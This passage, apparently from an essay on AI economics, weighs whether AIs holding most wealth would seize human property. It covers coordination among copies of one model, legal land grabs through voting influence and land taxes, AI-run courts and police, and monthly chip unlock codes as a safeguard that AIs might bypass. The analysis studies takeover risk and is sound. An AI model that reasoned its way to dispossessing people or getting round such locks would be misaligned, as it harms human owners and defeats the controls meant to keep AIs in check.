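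The strength of this argument depends on how much people own. Suppose AIs have 95% of all wealth and people have 5%. Taking the people's share would gain the AIs 5% of all wealth. If it also created a 10% chance that they would later lose everything to other AIs, their expected loss would be 10% of all wealth, so they should leave people alone. If people instead owned 95%, the AIs would gain 95% for the same expected loss. Fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people best when they own little. If people own nearly everything, as they do now, they need some other protection.

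AIs may also find it easy to stop protecting humans' property while still protecting their own. Pensioners are safe partly because young people will become pensioners, but an AI will never become a human. A rule that only humans could lose their property might not frighten AIs at all. Optimists reply that AIs might just as well divide along other lines, such as workers against owners, with some AIs and some people on each side. That seems possible if AIs differ widely in ability and goals, but less so if most are copies of a few models.

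The same uncertainty affects the argument that AIs couldn't organise a mass theft. Billions of independent AIs might never start, because each would be unsure whether the others would join in, but a billion copies of one model could reach the same decision without much discussion. A variety of developers and goals among AIs might help people, since some AIs could then gain by defending human property against the rest.

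AIs might not need to break any law to take land from people. Suppose they gained the vote, or enough influence over people who had it, and supported a tax on the full rental value of land. The owner of a flat that could hold several hundred server racks might owe more tax than they could pay, and would then have to sell. Other groups of AIs might oppose the tax in case they were next, but they would have little to fear if they could use the land profitably enough to pay it.

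Optimists generally expect AIs to enforce the law against other AIs, as people do with each other today. Courts and police run by AIs might keep order very well, but human owners would then depend on those AIs as kings depended on their soldiers. If the AIs had no use for money, the owners couldn't win back their loyalty with higher pay.

People could try to make seizure less profitable beforehand, for example by designing chips that stop working unless their owners send them a new code every month. If this cut the chance of a successful seizure from 0.9 to 0.45, the expected gain would fall from 60 to 15, and a modest amount of future trade would make paying the better choice. This would only work if the AIs couldn't bypass the locks or get the codes.
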